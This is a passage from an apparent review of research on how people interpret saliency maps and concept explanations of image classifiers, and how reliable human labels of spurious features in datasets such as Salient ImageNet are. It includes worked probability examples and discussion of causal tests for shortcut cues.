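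People are also more likely to notice a cue if they already suspect it, and several experiments gave them some reason to. In the husky and wolf experiment, two of the ten predictions were mistakes that hinted at the cue, and Kim and colleagues named the caption in their question. The 2022 study is the most informative because the researchers varied what people knew about the cue. None of the methods tested helped people notice it if they had not been told about it.

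To notice the reliance, people also need to see images that contain the cue, preferably ones that show its effect, such as a husky on snow that the classifier labels as a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately showed people one such husky and one wolf without snow. An auditor who picks photographs at random may not see either kind of image.

Suppose 95 per cent of wolves in a collection are on snow and 95 per cent of huskies are not. If the auditor looks at five of each, the chance of seeing at least one wolf without snow is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The chance of seeing at least one husky on snow is the same, so the chance of seeing both is only about 5 per cent. With 50 of each, the chance of seeing both would be about 85 per cent, but the auditor would have to study 100 photographs and their maps.

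These conditions don't ensure success. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the caption was visible, the question drew attention to it, and it appeared in every photograph, yet people did no better than chance. One important difference from the husky and wolf experiment is that these participants also had to recognise when a conspicuous cue was irrelevant, because the networks often didn't rely on the caption.

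People therefore seem better at finding a shortcut that exists than at ruling out one that doesn't. Achtibat and colleagues' result and the false alarm over the captions on cabs are consistent with this. The evidence is limited, because few of these experiments measured both missed shortcuts and false alarms for the same cue and kind of map.

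## How do readers' expectations shape what they see?

A reader who looks at a photograph of a cow on grass already knows that cows are often found on grass, and probably assumes that a network trained to recognise cows uses the cow. The reader had both beliefs before seeing the saliency map or the grid of photographs, and both can affect how they interpret what they see.

### Objects in their usual scenes

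Psychologists were studying how surroundings affect recognition long before saliency maps existed. Palmer (1975), in *The effects of contextual scenes on the identification of objects*, showed people a drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, and then an object to identify. They were more accurate when the object suited the scene. A teaching sheet by ShortCutsTV (2017) describes a condition in which the object did not belong in the scene but looked like something that did. After the kitchen, people saw a mailbox shaped like a loaf of bread, which they could mistake for a loaf if they relied too much on the scene.

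The arrangement of objects also affects recognition. Bar and Ullman (1996) found in *Spatial context in recognition* that people recognised individual objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects in a scene were properly positioned relative to each other. Other researchers have drawn scenes that break the usual relations, such as a fire hydrant in a kitchen or floating in mid-air. *Sometimes it helps to be taken out of context*, a later paper on memory for objects, cites several experiments as evidence that context helps people identify objects.

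People may form an expectation without recognising any object. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues cite work by Torralba and Oliva showing that the structure and colour of a small patch can be enough to tell an indoor scene from an outdoor one, or a desert from a meadow.

Participants in these studies had to identify an object, whereas someone reading a saliency map has to work out what caused a network's output. The same habits plausibly affect both tasks, but this is an inference, because none of the studies involved explanations of networks.

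### Comparing a map with one's own explanation

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start by assuming a network would label a photograph as they would. In this theory, when people see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and shift their belief towards the label whose map matches best.

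The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, e is the saliency map and c is a label. P(c | x) is the reader's belief, before seeing the map, that the network chose c. The term p(e | c, x) measures how well the map fits that label, and the sum covers all the labels the reader is considering. The fit depends on similarity:

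p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ[1 − sim(e, e_c)])

Here e_c is the map people would draw for label c, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 0 if the two maps share no highlighted pixels and 1 if they highlight the same pixels in the same proportions. The number λ sets how quickly the fit falls as the maps diverge. It is the only number in the theory the researchers adjusted to match people's answers.

The researchers tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels they thought the network had given it. One label was always correct. A group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another 46 also saw saliency maps. Two other groups drew around the regions that mattered for each label, and the researchers averaged these drawings to get e_c.

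When people predicted the network's label without maps, they chose the photograph's correct label in 73 per cent of trials, although the network had been right on only a third of the photographs. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that people project their own judgement onto the network. People might instead expect networks to be accurate, which would produce the same result. The maps improved people's predictions by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong, but made them about 3 points worse when it was right.

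The theory's predictions for individual photographs fit people's answers closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Some of the fit probably comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from people who judged the same photographs without maps. In a planned test, the full theory predicted answers significantly better than the starting beliefs alone, so the comparison of maps seems to improve the predictions.

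The experiment is weaker evidence of whether people expect a map to include the background. For the correct label, the instructions told people to "enclose" the named object, so most of them presumably drew around it. If they had been asked what a network would need to recognise a cow, they might have included some grass.

### A map that covers the cow and the grass

With two labels, the theory reduces to a simple rule:

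odds after = odds before × exp(λ[sim(e, e₁) − sim(e, e₂)])

Suppose the map covers a cow and the grass around it, and the reader must decide whether the network chose "cow" or "bull". The reader would draw the same map for both labels, so the similarities are equal and the odds stay the same, however much grass the map covers. The grass lowers both similarities, but the rule uses only the difference between them.

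The theory predicts which label people think the network chose. We can extend it to predict what they think the network used, though this extension is untested. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that λ = 5 and that a reader gives odds of 4 to 1 that the network uses the cow and not the grass. The reader expects the map to cover only whichever of the two the network uses.

| The map highlights | Similarity to the expected cow map | Similarity to the expected grass map | Belief that the network uses the cow |
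|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cow | 1 | 0 | 99.8% |
| The cow and an equal area of grass | 0.71 | 0.71 | 80% |
| The cow and nearly twice as much grass | 0.6 | 0.8 | 60% |
| Only the grass | 0 | 1 | 3% |

This reader would change their mind if the map highlighted only the grass, but not if it also covered the cow. If the map highlights equal areas of each, the reader stays exactly as confident as before that the cow explains the model's output. Even when it highlights nearly twice as much grass as cow, the reader still thinks the cow is the more likely explanation.

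The reader could also consider that the network uses both the cow and the grass, which would match the mixed map perfectly. Suppose the reader initially gives this explanation a probability of 5 per cent and keeps the other 95 per cent split 4 to 1 between the cow alone and the grass alone. After seeing equal areas of cow and grass, the reader gives the combined explanation only 19 per cent and still gives the cow alone 65 per cent.

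Knowing what a scene usually contains could make the error worse. A reader who thinks of grass as part of what a cow normally looks like may expect even a sound network's map to include some. The map showing both cow and grass then perfectly matches what they expect for a cow, and their confidence rises from 80 to about 95 per cent.

### Believing explanations of wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how often people believe a network's prediction when it comes with an explanation. It tested four methods, with 50 people in each study. The methods were Grad-CAM; BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions and displays it as a heatmap; and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match regions of the photograph to "prototypes", patches of training photographs.

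The researchers hid the label names so that people had to judge from the explanation. Most of the tests used bird species that non-experts would find hard to tell apart. The table shows how often people thought the prediction was correct.

| Method and photographs | When it was correct | When it was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
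| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

With every explanation method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The evidence for confirmation bias is stronger than the evidence that explanations create trust, because nobody judged the predictions without an explanation. Yang and colleagues found that people who saw no maps also tended to expect correct answers, so the explanations in Kim and colleagues' study may have failed to correct an existing belief rather than created a new one.

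In a harder task, people saw explanations for four possible labels and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, they succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong. Showing people the true labels of ImageNet photographs did not improve their accuracy, which fell slightly from 51.2 to 49.2 per cent when the network was right. The researchers suggest that knowing the label led people to prefer maps that covered the object well. This would fit the theory, but a drop of 2 percentage points among groups of 50 could easily be chance.

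In the Grad-CAM studies, the correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and how closely its map covered the object was close to zero. This result fits less well with the theory that people believe a prediction because its map covers the object they expect, since their confidence should then rise as the map covers the object more closely. Perhaps most of the maps covered the object well enough that small differences didn't matter, but people may also judge maps by something other than overlap.

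Prototype-based methods show a different mismatch. A reader who sees two patches side by side is likely to assume that the network matched them for the reason they look alike. But people's ratings of how similar the patches were correlated at only 0.06 with ProtoTree's own scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that such detailed ratings are unreliable, and that HIVE hid the activation values these methods use. The poor results for prototypes may therefore be partly due to the test.

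### Segments chosen by people and by programs

If people judge an explanation by what they would have chosen themselves, it matters whether their choices also work for the network. Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested this by showing people and a network the same small pieces of 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. They blacked out all but 5 per cent of each photograph.

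The researchers chose the visible part of each photograph in four ways. One used the eye movements of an earlier group of 25 people, and another used the outlines those people drew around the areas they thought most relevant. The other two used saliency maps of a ResNet-152, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with XRAI, which scores whole segments of a photograph. New participants then saw a label and a segment and decided whether the two matched. In the stricter version, with 24 people, a wrong label was always the similar alternative, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse.

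The table gives the results for lighthouses and windmills. The network had to rank the right label among its top five of 365, so its scores are not directly comparable with people's.

| How the researchers chose the visible 5 per cent | People correct | Network correct |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 96.0% | 35% |
| Drawings | 95.8% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 85.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 92.5% | 50% |

People and the network both did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM on these photographs. When the segments were chosen by people, participants did almost equally well whether the segments came from eye movements or drawings, but the network did far better with the drawings. Müller and colleagues suggest that the eye-movement segments were too fragmented for the network. People could ignore the gaps between the pieces as long as the important parts were visible.

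The ranking of methods also changed with the type of photograph. For offices and dining rooms, people made errors in 16.2 per cent of trials with XRAI and 6.0 per cent with Grad-CAM. The network could not identify any of these rooms from 5 per cent of the photograph. When the researchers revealed larger areas, it did better with XRAI than with any other method. A segment that makes sense to a person may therefore not be the most informative one for the network, and vice versa. All the network's scores also depend on how it handles large black areas, which it had not seen in training.

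### What five pictures have in common

A concept-based explanation shows small crops from other photographs that activate the network similarly to part of the photograph it has classified. The reader has to work out what the crops share, as with a grid of strongly activating photographs. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested which differences between the crops and the classified photograph affect people's judgement.

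The 33 participants evaluated a system that supposedly classified photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. Each explanation had five crops. There was no real network, and Müller chose the crops by hand to control what they showed. Participants rated how well the system had done its job, from 0 to 100, and wrote a short label for what it had "seen". The last two columns show how often these labels mentioned the person's position relative to the tracks, or what the person was doing.

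| What the crops showed, compared with the photograph | Average rating | Labels that mention the tracks | Labels that mention the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position, same action | 62.8 | 93.8% | 55.6% |
| Same position, various actions | 54.8 | 93.8% | 36.8% |
| Same position, one wrong action | 56.6 | 96.4% | 35.1% |
| Various positions, same action | 39.9 | 87.1% | 37.1% |
| Only a surface feature, such as red clothing | 31.9 | 12.1% | 30.9% |

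People rated explanations that showed various actions about the same as explanations that showed one wrong action, but they were much more critical when the position was wrong. Müller had expected them to prefer the various actions. If the photograph shows someone walking on the tracks, crops of people walking, standing and sitting there suggest that the system represents being on the tracks in general, while five crops of people standing suggest that it has misclassified walking as standing.

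In the fourth kind of explanation, which is especially relevant to co-occurrence, the five crops might all show someone walking, but on the tracks, beside them or away from them. The action was the clearest thing the crops had in common, but only 37 per cent of the labels mentioned it, while 87 per cent mentioned the tracks. This suggests that participants described details relevant to danger more than what the crops shared. If a real network had responded to walking, many participants would have missed it.

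However, the crops usually showed tracks as well as people, so a label such as "person near tracks" could be accurate. Müller also asked for only a word or a short phrase, so some participants may have noticed the action and left it out. Participants did complain about other differences that had little to do with danger, such as snow in one crop, or women in the crops when the photograph showed a man. So we can't be sure whether people overlooked the wrong actions or saw them and didn't mind.

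Explanations can also change how people judge the image itself. In Müller's *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, participants decided whether to discard faulty chocolate bars. Heatmaps led them to discard more bars when the faults were large but inconspicuous, and fewer when the faults were smaller but easier to see. This happened only when participants relied on the heatmap without checking the original image.

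### Ratings of trust and clarity

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation is clear or trustworthy, because this is easier than testing what people have understood. In Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi's *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps from three versions of a network. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The third had adversarial training plus a step that smooths its internal activations.

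The students saw maps for 20 images from each version, without knowing which version had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the network's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The table also gives two measurements of the networks on CIFAR-10, one of the study's two image datasets. The faithfulness test removes the pixels a map marks as most important and measures how much the network's accuracy falls.

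| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The students trusted the first network least, although it was about 10 points more accurate than the others on unaltered images. The other two resisted adversarial changes much better, but the students could not tell this from a map. Their ratings also differed far more than the faithfulness scores did. One reason they gave for finding a map the most comprehensible was that it "better matches the object".

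Bhusal and colleagues set out to learn whether people found the smoothed maps clearer and more convincing, and the ratings are good evidence that they did. The ratings don't show that people understood the networks better, because the study did not test whether the students could predict what the networks would do or identify the features the networks used. If a network relies on grass to recognise cows, people may be dissatisfied with a map that correctly highlights the grass and give a high rating to one that wrongly highlights the cow.

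Ratings can also reflect whether people agree with the system's decision. In Müller's railway study, participants gave the system an average of 44 to 51 points for an explanation based on clothing when they agreed with its decision, but only 33 to 41 for a precise explanation when they disagreed. The instructions allowed them to consider the decision, so this was not a mistake, but it makes the ratings a poor measure of what they learned from the explanation.

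People's ratings of their own understanding don't solve the problem either. HIVE's participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 on average after the task, and at 3.5 once they had seen their scores. Several said they had done worse than expected, and none said they had done better. People's confidence in DINOv2's features was similarly misplaced.

### When the expected answer is right

Networks trained to recognise objects often use the object, so a map that matches the reader's expectation can be good evidence. Drawings from Müller and colleagues' segment study support this. For lighthouses and windmills, the areas people drew as relevant helped the network more than the areas selected by either saliency method, even though those methods were meant to explain that network. Revealing more of the surroundings also tended to make the network perform worse. This shows that the object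 was often enough for the network to identify the photograph, but not that the network made no use of the background when it was given the whole scene. The simple rule of choosing the main object also did well in the experiments with covered photographs.

When a saliency map matches a reader's expectations, how much the match should count as evidence depends on how common shortcuts are. Suppose that 90 of 100 networks use the object and 10 use the background. A saliency method highlights mainly the object for 80 per cent of the first group and, wrongly, for 40 per cent of the second. Of the 76 networks whose maps highlight the object, 72 really use it, so a reader who accepts these maps is right 95 per cent of the time. An auditor who accepts such maps in a collection where half of the networks use the background is right only 67 per cent of the time.

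A map that contradicts the reader's expectation also deserves attention, even when the expectation is usually right. In the first collection, 24 networks have maps that highlight mainly the background, and 6 of these rely on it. Seeing such a map therefore raises the chance of a shortcut from 10 to 25 per cent.

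## How reliable are human labels of which features are spurious?

Researchers have built datasets of spurious cues by showing people photographs that strongly activate a network unit, along with heatmaps. People decide what feature the unit responds to and judge whether that feature belongs to the object. Other researchers then use these labels to measure how much networks rely on spurious cues, so if someone misidentifies the feature, the error can end up in the measurements.

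### Five workers and a majority vote

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, collected labels for 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, because the units of such networks tend to be easier for people to interpret. The last hidden layer has 2,048 units, and the researchers chose five for each class by importance:

importance = average activation × weight in the class's score

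The average covers the training photographs that the network assigns to the class. A unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the class's score on average. The score is a sum of such terms, so this step measures exactly how much each unit contributes. It doesn't show what in the photographs activates the unit, so the researchers relied on people to identify that.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw five photographs from the class, the ones that activated the unit most. Each came with a heatmap of where the unit was active and an "amplified" copy, optimised to increase the activation. They also saw the class's name and definition, links to Wikipedia and three more photographs of the object.

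Five workers judged each of the 1,160 features, deciding whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They also gave reasons and rated their confidence. The researchers labelled a feature spurious for its class if most workers chose "separate object" or "background", and core if most chose the main object. They labelled 160 features spurious across 93 classes, including all five features for each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

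### The cougar and the wires

For one feature of the class "cougar", the heatmap covered both the animal and some wires. The wires stood out in the amplified image, so Singla and Feizi concluded that the feature focuses on them. The amplified image is better evidence than the heatmap because it shows that changing the wires can increase the activation, but it doesn't show how much the cougar contributes.

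Workers seem to have relied mainly on the heatmaps. In the reasons they gave, the word "highlighted" appears more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times. This is partly because the instructions told them to ignore the amplified images unless the highlighted region covered several objects. The instructions also gave wires as an example of something that is not part of a cougar, so anyone who later labelled this feature had already read the answer.

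To check the 160 spurious labels, the researchers took the 65 photographs in each class that most activated the unit. They showed workers the top five and bottom five, with heatmaps, and asked whether the heatmaps focused on the same thing. For 152 of the 160 features (95 per cent), most workers said they did.

This is good evidence that the heatmaps keep marking the same attribute, so researchers can use them to find many more photographs of it. But it doesn't show that the attribute causes the activation. All 65 photographs are labelled "cougar". If the unit responded only to wires in front of tawny fur, the heatmaps could mark the wires every time, and the workers would be right to answer "same". The cause could also lie outside the marked region, as it did for the feature that was active on a bare floor because of spilled pills.

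Singla and Feizi also added noise to the marked regions and measured the drop in accuracy. For the class "drake", a standard ResNet-50 lost at least 41.5 percentage points when the noise covered any one of the spurious features, such as the water, and at most 4.6 when it covered a core feature. But across all classes, noise reduced accuracy about as much in core regions as in spurious ones. They took this to mean that networks don't distinguish between the two. Another possible reason is that the regions can overlap, as a later paper on the dataset acknowledges.

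### Extending the labels to every class

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) labelled five features for each of the remaining 768 classes, which brought the total to 630 spurious features out of 5,000, spread across 357 classes. A label still needed agreement from only three of the five workers.

The stricter rule applied to the validation. Workers saw 15 heatmaps per feature, drawn from the top 260 photographs instead of the top 65. According to the paper's appendix, a feature passed only if at least four of five workers said that the heatmaps focused on the same attribute, and at least four did not single out any heatmap as different. (The main text mentions only a majority.)

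Of the 5,000 features, most of which are core, 95.3 per cent passed. The pass rate was 96.5 per cent for core features and 86.8 per cent for spurious ones. The 2021 figure of 95 per cent covered only spurious features, so the comparable figure here is 86.8 per cent. Some of the drop probably comes from the harder test. For the 83 of 630 spurious features that failed, we can't be confident that the heatmaps mark the same thing throughout.

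In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) tested whether the features labelled spurious affect the accuracy of other networks. For each class with a spurious feature, they ranked the validation photographs by how strongly each one activated the spurious units, then compared accuracy on the ten highest and the ten lowest. For all 89 networks, accuracy was 10 to 30 per cent lower on the ten lowest, where the cue was weak or absent.

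This suggests that the labels pick out something that many networks use, even though they come from a single network. It is weaker evidence about any particular cue, because the two groups of photographs can differ in other ways. For example, a photograph of an otter on land lacks the usual water, but the otter may also be in an unusual pose.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Photographs that show the cue without the object avoid this problem. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for such photographs. They call a spurious feature "harmful" if it alone is enough to make a network output the label.

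They also used the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but they examined combinations of units. For each class, they multiplied every unit's activation by its weight in the class's score. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations along which the class's training photographs vary most. This splits the score into parts:

f(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

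Here f(x) is the class's score for photograph x, and each α is the contribution of one component.

This approach can find cues that appear in only some of the photographs. A bird feeder is visible in about 15 per cent of the training photographs of hummingbirds. Suppose a unit adds 3 to the score for those photographs and nothing for the rest. It adds 0.45 on average, so Singla and Feizi's measure would rank it below a unit that adds 0.6 for every photograph. Their method did not find the feeder. A class may have no spurious label in Salient ImageNet because nobody was shown the right unit.

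For each class, a labeller saw ten components. Each came with a feature visualisation, the five training photographs to which it contributed most, and a Grad-CAM map for all six images. The labeller marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- the feature visualisation mainly showed something that was not part of the class
- all five photographs showed the same thing
- the maps were mostly off the object.

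The researchers built each feature visualisation from a plain grey image, so a feeder in the result can't be left over from a photograph. In an amplified photograph of a cougar, by contrast, the wires could have come from the original photograph.

One machine-learning researcher labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and removed 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. This check could remove wrong labels but could not find spurious components the researcher had missed, because the second person looked only at components already marked.

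Neuhaus and colleagues found that about 3 per cent of the components were spurious, compared with 13 per cent of the features in the extended Salient ImageNet. They attribute their lower figure to stricter criteria, though the two projects also used different networks and analysed different kinds of internal representation.

The researchers then sorted nine million images from the OpenImages collection by each component's contribution, and looked for ones with the cue but not the object. They found photographs of feeders that four networks all labelled "hummingbird", graffiti labelled "freight car" and plants labelled "koala". Two of the feeder photographs showed bees, but the networks still labelled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet label.

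They used such images to build a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 images for each of 100 features. An image was included only if two people agreed that it contained the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four networks gave it the wrong label. Because the images were selected partly for being mislabelled, the dataset proves that these mistakes happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

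In a small, rough check without this selection, the researchers collected ten images each of hummingbird feeders, US flags without a flagpole, and canals or buildings without a gondola. Their adversarially trained network classified 6 of the feeder images as "hummingbird", 7 of the flag images as "flagpole" and 8 of the canal or building images as "gondola". When they removed the positive contributions of the components labelled spurious, these numbers fell to 3, 0 and 4. This is good evidence that those components helped cause the mistakes, at least for these three classes.

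To compare networks, the researchers measured how often each one gave the class label a higher probability for a real test photograph of the class than for an image with only the cue. A network that ignores the cue should score close to 1. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 0.63, but the researchers had used it to help select the images, so its score is probably too low. A vision transformer not used in the selection averaged 0.85. The same design scored 0.92 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that has separate labels for some of the cues, such as bird feeders.

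The test misses any cue that affects the score only when the object is also present, as in the invented network that needs both the dumbbell and the arm. The name given to a cue can also be wrong. Many of the images that the search found for "hummingbird" showed red flowers, and hummingbird feeders often have parts that imitate flowers. An image of a feeder without a bird separates the feeder's effect on the score from the bird's, but not from that of the feeder's red plastic petals.

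### Is water part of a boat?

Even someone who knows exactly what a unit responds to may not know whether to call it spurious. For example, a unit that helps a model recognise boats may respond to water. Water is not part of a boat, and a boat on a trailer is still a boat, but boats are usually on water, so a person who sees a blurry shape on a lake will reasonably guess that it is a boat.

The reliability of these labels depends on how researchers word the question. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label. Under this definition, workers marked "limbs" as spurious for "dog", because a dog is still recognisable when its limbs aren't visible. Singla and Feizi therefore asked workers instead whether the attribute is part of the object. Neuhaus and colleagues' definition of a harmful feature also includes a criterion about the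 network.

| Question | A dog's legs | Water around a boat |
|---|---|---|
| Is it part of the object? | Yes, so core | No, so spurious |
| Does the label still apply without it? | Yes, so spurious | Yes, so spurious |
| Does it produce the label by itself? | Depends on the network | Depends on the network |

Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the class, so it makes no sense to call a feature spurious without naming the class. Water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore". Singla and colleagues show a feature, probably mountains, that workers labelled spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". Wang and colleagues report that 63.8 per cent of the spurious features are core for some other class.

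Sometimes the fault lies in the photograph's label. The body of a car is a spurious feature for "car wheel", and networks were on average 54.2 per cent less accurate on car-wheel photographs when it was prominent. But if a photograph shows a whole car and the network answers with a type of car, it is hard to call that a mistake. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when the spurious feature was prominent in 15.7 per cent of the classes they studied. In the five most extreme classes, 80 per cent of the photographs with the strongest spurious features contained several labelled objects, compared with 8 per cent of those with the weakest.

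A spurious feature can also help. In one photograph, most of a matchstick is outside the frame, and the network gets the label right because of the flame. Singla and colleagues looked for classes in which the spurious and core features had opposite activation patterns. In 84 of these classes, the spurious features were more active on photographs the network had wrongly assigned to the class. In the other 17, they were more active on photographs that belonged to it. We can't tell from the label "spurious" whether a network would do better without the feature.

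### What a split vote means

When three workers choose "background" and two choose "main object", they may disagree about what the heatmap marks or where the object ends, or some may not have looked carefully. Asking more people helps mainly with carelessness. If the heatmap is ambiguous, the researchers need a clearer picture or an intervention on the image. If the object's boundary is ambiguous, they have to decide what counts as part of the object, and the right choice depends on what the network is for.

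A majority rule treats a vote of three to two the same as a unanimous one. This matters because spurious features are rare. Suppose that 500 of 5,000 features are spurious, and that each worker is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five is right 94 per cent of the time. It correctly labels 471 of the spurious features, but also labels about 261 core features spurious, so 36 per cent of the spurious labels are wrong. Requiring four votes for a spurious label would reduce that to about 8 per cent, but would miss 131 of the spurious features.

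The workers' errors aren't independent, because they all see the same five photographs, so even a unanimous vote can be wrong. Singla and Feizi published the workers' anonymised answers with the dataset, so users can at least exclude labels decided by a close vote.

*SpurLens* (2025) describes a program that automates part of the labelling when looking for spurious cues in models that process images and text. It uses an object detector to rank images by whether a named cue is present. On ImageNet, people agreed with the detector on 84 per cent of the top-ranked images and 95 per cent of the bottom-ranked ones. For 20 pairs of objects and cues from the COCO dataset, the program's estimates of how much each cue affected a model correlated at 0.988 with estimates based on people's labels. These people only had to say whether a named thing was in a photograph, which is much easier than working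 out what a unit responds to, so their high agreement does not show that the labels in Salient ImageNet are reliable.

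## Which checks separate a cause from something that accompanies it?

Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) used saliency maps to look for shortcuts in skin-cancer classifiers in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*. They trained 30 networks based on Inception to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs of skin. On average, the networks scored a random melanoma higher than a random harmless mole about 85 per cent of the time.

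Two of the networks performed equally well overall but seemed to work differently. In one example, the first correctly identified a melanoma with a confidence of 0.999, while the second mistook a melanoma for a mole with a confidence of 0.996. For the second network, maps from Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP (an approximate version of SHAP) highlighted the photograph's dark corners, which can appear when an instrument's round field of view doesn't fill the frame. Young and colleagues inferred that the network had learned to use the corners as a spurious cue.

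This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding or removing corners. The maps did change when they randomised a network's weights, but that shows only that the maps depend on the network. The corners may have been bright in the maps because they stand out, as the watermarks did in Clark and colleagues' experiments.

### Adding and removing the corners

A test could start with photographs in which the lesion is well away from the corners. The researcher replaces any dark corners with skin from the same photograph, and pastes dark corners from another photograph into those without them. Neither edit changes the lesion's pixels. For comparison, the researcher also makes irrelevant edits of the same size, such as swapping one area of skin for another or darkening the edge of the photograph midway between two corners.

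Measuring the change in the network's log-odds is better than counting changed diagnoses, because a feature can have a large influence without changing the diagnosis. For example, a confidence of 0.996 means odds of 249 to 1 in favour of a mole, or log-odds of about 5.5. If removing the corners shifted the log-odds by 2 towards melanoma, the odds would fall to about 34 to 1, but the diagnosis would still be "mole".

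The network misclassified a melanoma as a mole, so we would expect dark corners to lower its log-odds of melanoma. The table gives invented average changes in the log-odds for four possible outcomes.

| Adding corners | Removing corners | Irrelevant edits | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | +1.9 | At most 0.1 either way | The network uses dark corners as evidence for a mole |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | At most 0.1 either way | The network doesn't rely on the corners in these photographs |
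| −2.0 | +1.9 | About 2 either way | The network reacts to dark patches or to editing in general |
| 0.0 | +1.9 | At most 0.1 either way | The corners may matter only together with something else in the original photographs |

The first outcome would support Young and colleagues' inference, and the second would count strongly against it. The other two would require more tests. The researcher should also run the test on the network whose maps did not suggest a problem. If the maps are right, the corners should have a large effect on one network and little effect on the other.

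Even the first outcome wouldn't show where the model's reliance on dark corners came from. The researcher could check whether dark corners predict the diagnosis in the training data by comparing how often they appear in images of moles and of melanomas.

The test also matters for how people use the maps. Young and colleagues suggest that a saliency map that highlights a clinically irrelevant region could be a signal to ignore the prediction. If the test had the second outcome, people following this rule would discard predictions that did not depend on the corners.

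### What each check can establish

The corner test replaces part of an image, which is one of four main ways to separate a cause from its companions.

| Check | What it can establish | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find photographs with one feature but not the other | Whether the network responds to one without the other in natural images | The photographs may differ in other ways |
| Cover or replace part of a photograph | Whether that region matters in that photograph | The network may react to the edit, and several properties may share the region |
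| Generate pairs of images that differ in one property | Whether that property matters, even if it overlaps with another | The generator may change other properties too |
| Change a feature inside the network | Whether the output depends on that feature | It doesn't show what in the image activates the feature, and other features may compensate |

Neuhaus and colleagues used the first check when they collected photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds. A researcher could also compare photographs of moles with and without the dark corners, but the two sets might come from different clinics or instruments.

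Examples of the second check are the covered squares in the 2021 experiment with InceptionV1 and the insertion test for Causal Feature Explanation. Sharma's aircraft study shows why this check needs a comparison edit. Blurring a three-by-three block of patches around where a feature was most active changed the network's label in 22.0 per cent of cases. Blurring a random block of the same size changed it in 4.5 per cent, so most of the effect came from the region's content rather than from blurring itself.

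Sharma also applied the fourth check to the same eight features. He set each feature to zero everywhere in the image and passed the result through the rest of the network. The score for the correct label fell by only 0.098 on average, compared with 4.5 for the larger blur, and no labels changed. The regions mattered, but no single feature was decisive. Sharma suggests that the network spreads its evidence over several features, in which case removing one at a time underestimates the importance of the landing gear or the windows.

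Changing the inside of a network can also affect more than the cue being tested. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, studied a VGG-16 network that used a watermark as evidence for the label "safe". They set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another, and found that these channels helped the network but were not decisive for the label. One of them also helped it recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting that channel could therefore make the network worse on images without watermarks, so a lower score after deletion wouldn't prove that the watermark was responsible. Erasing the watermark from the image would be a more direct test.

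### Measuring the effect of one property

Covering a region can't separate colour from shape, because both occupy the same pixels. To control such properties separately, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues wrote a program that draws two kinds of imaginary animal out of blocks (*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, 2022). A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a "Stretchy" has that pair moved outwards. For a small range of leg positions, an animal is equally likely to be either.

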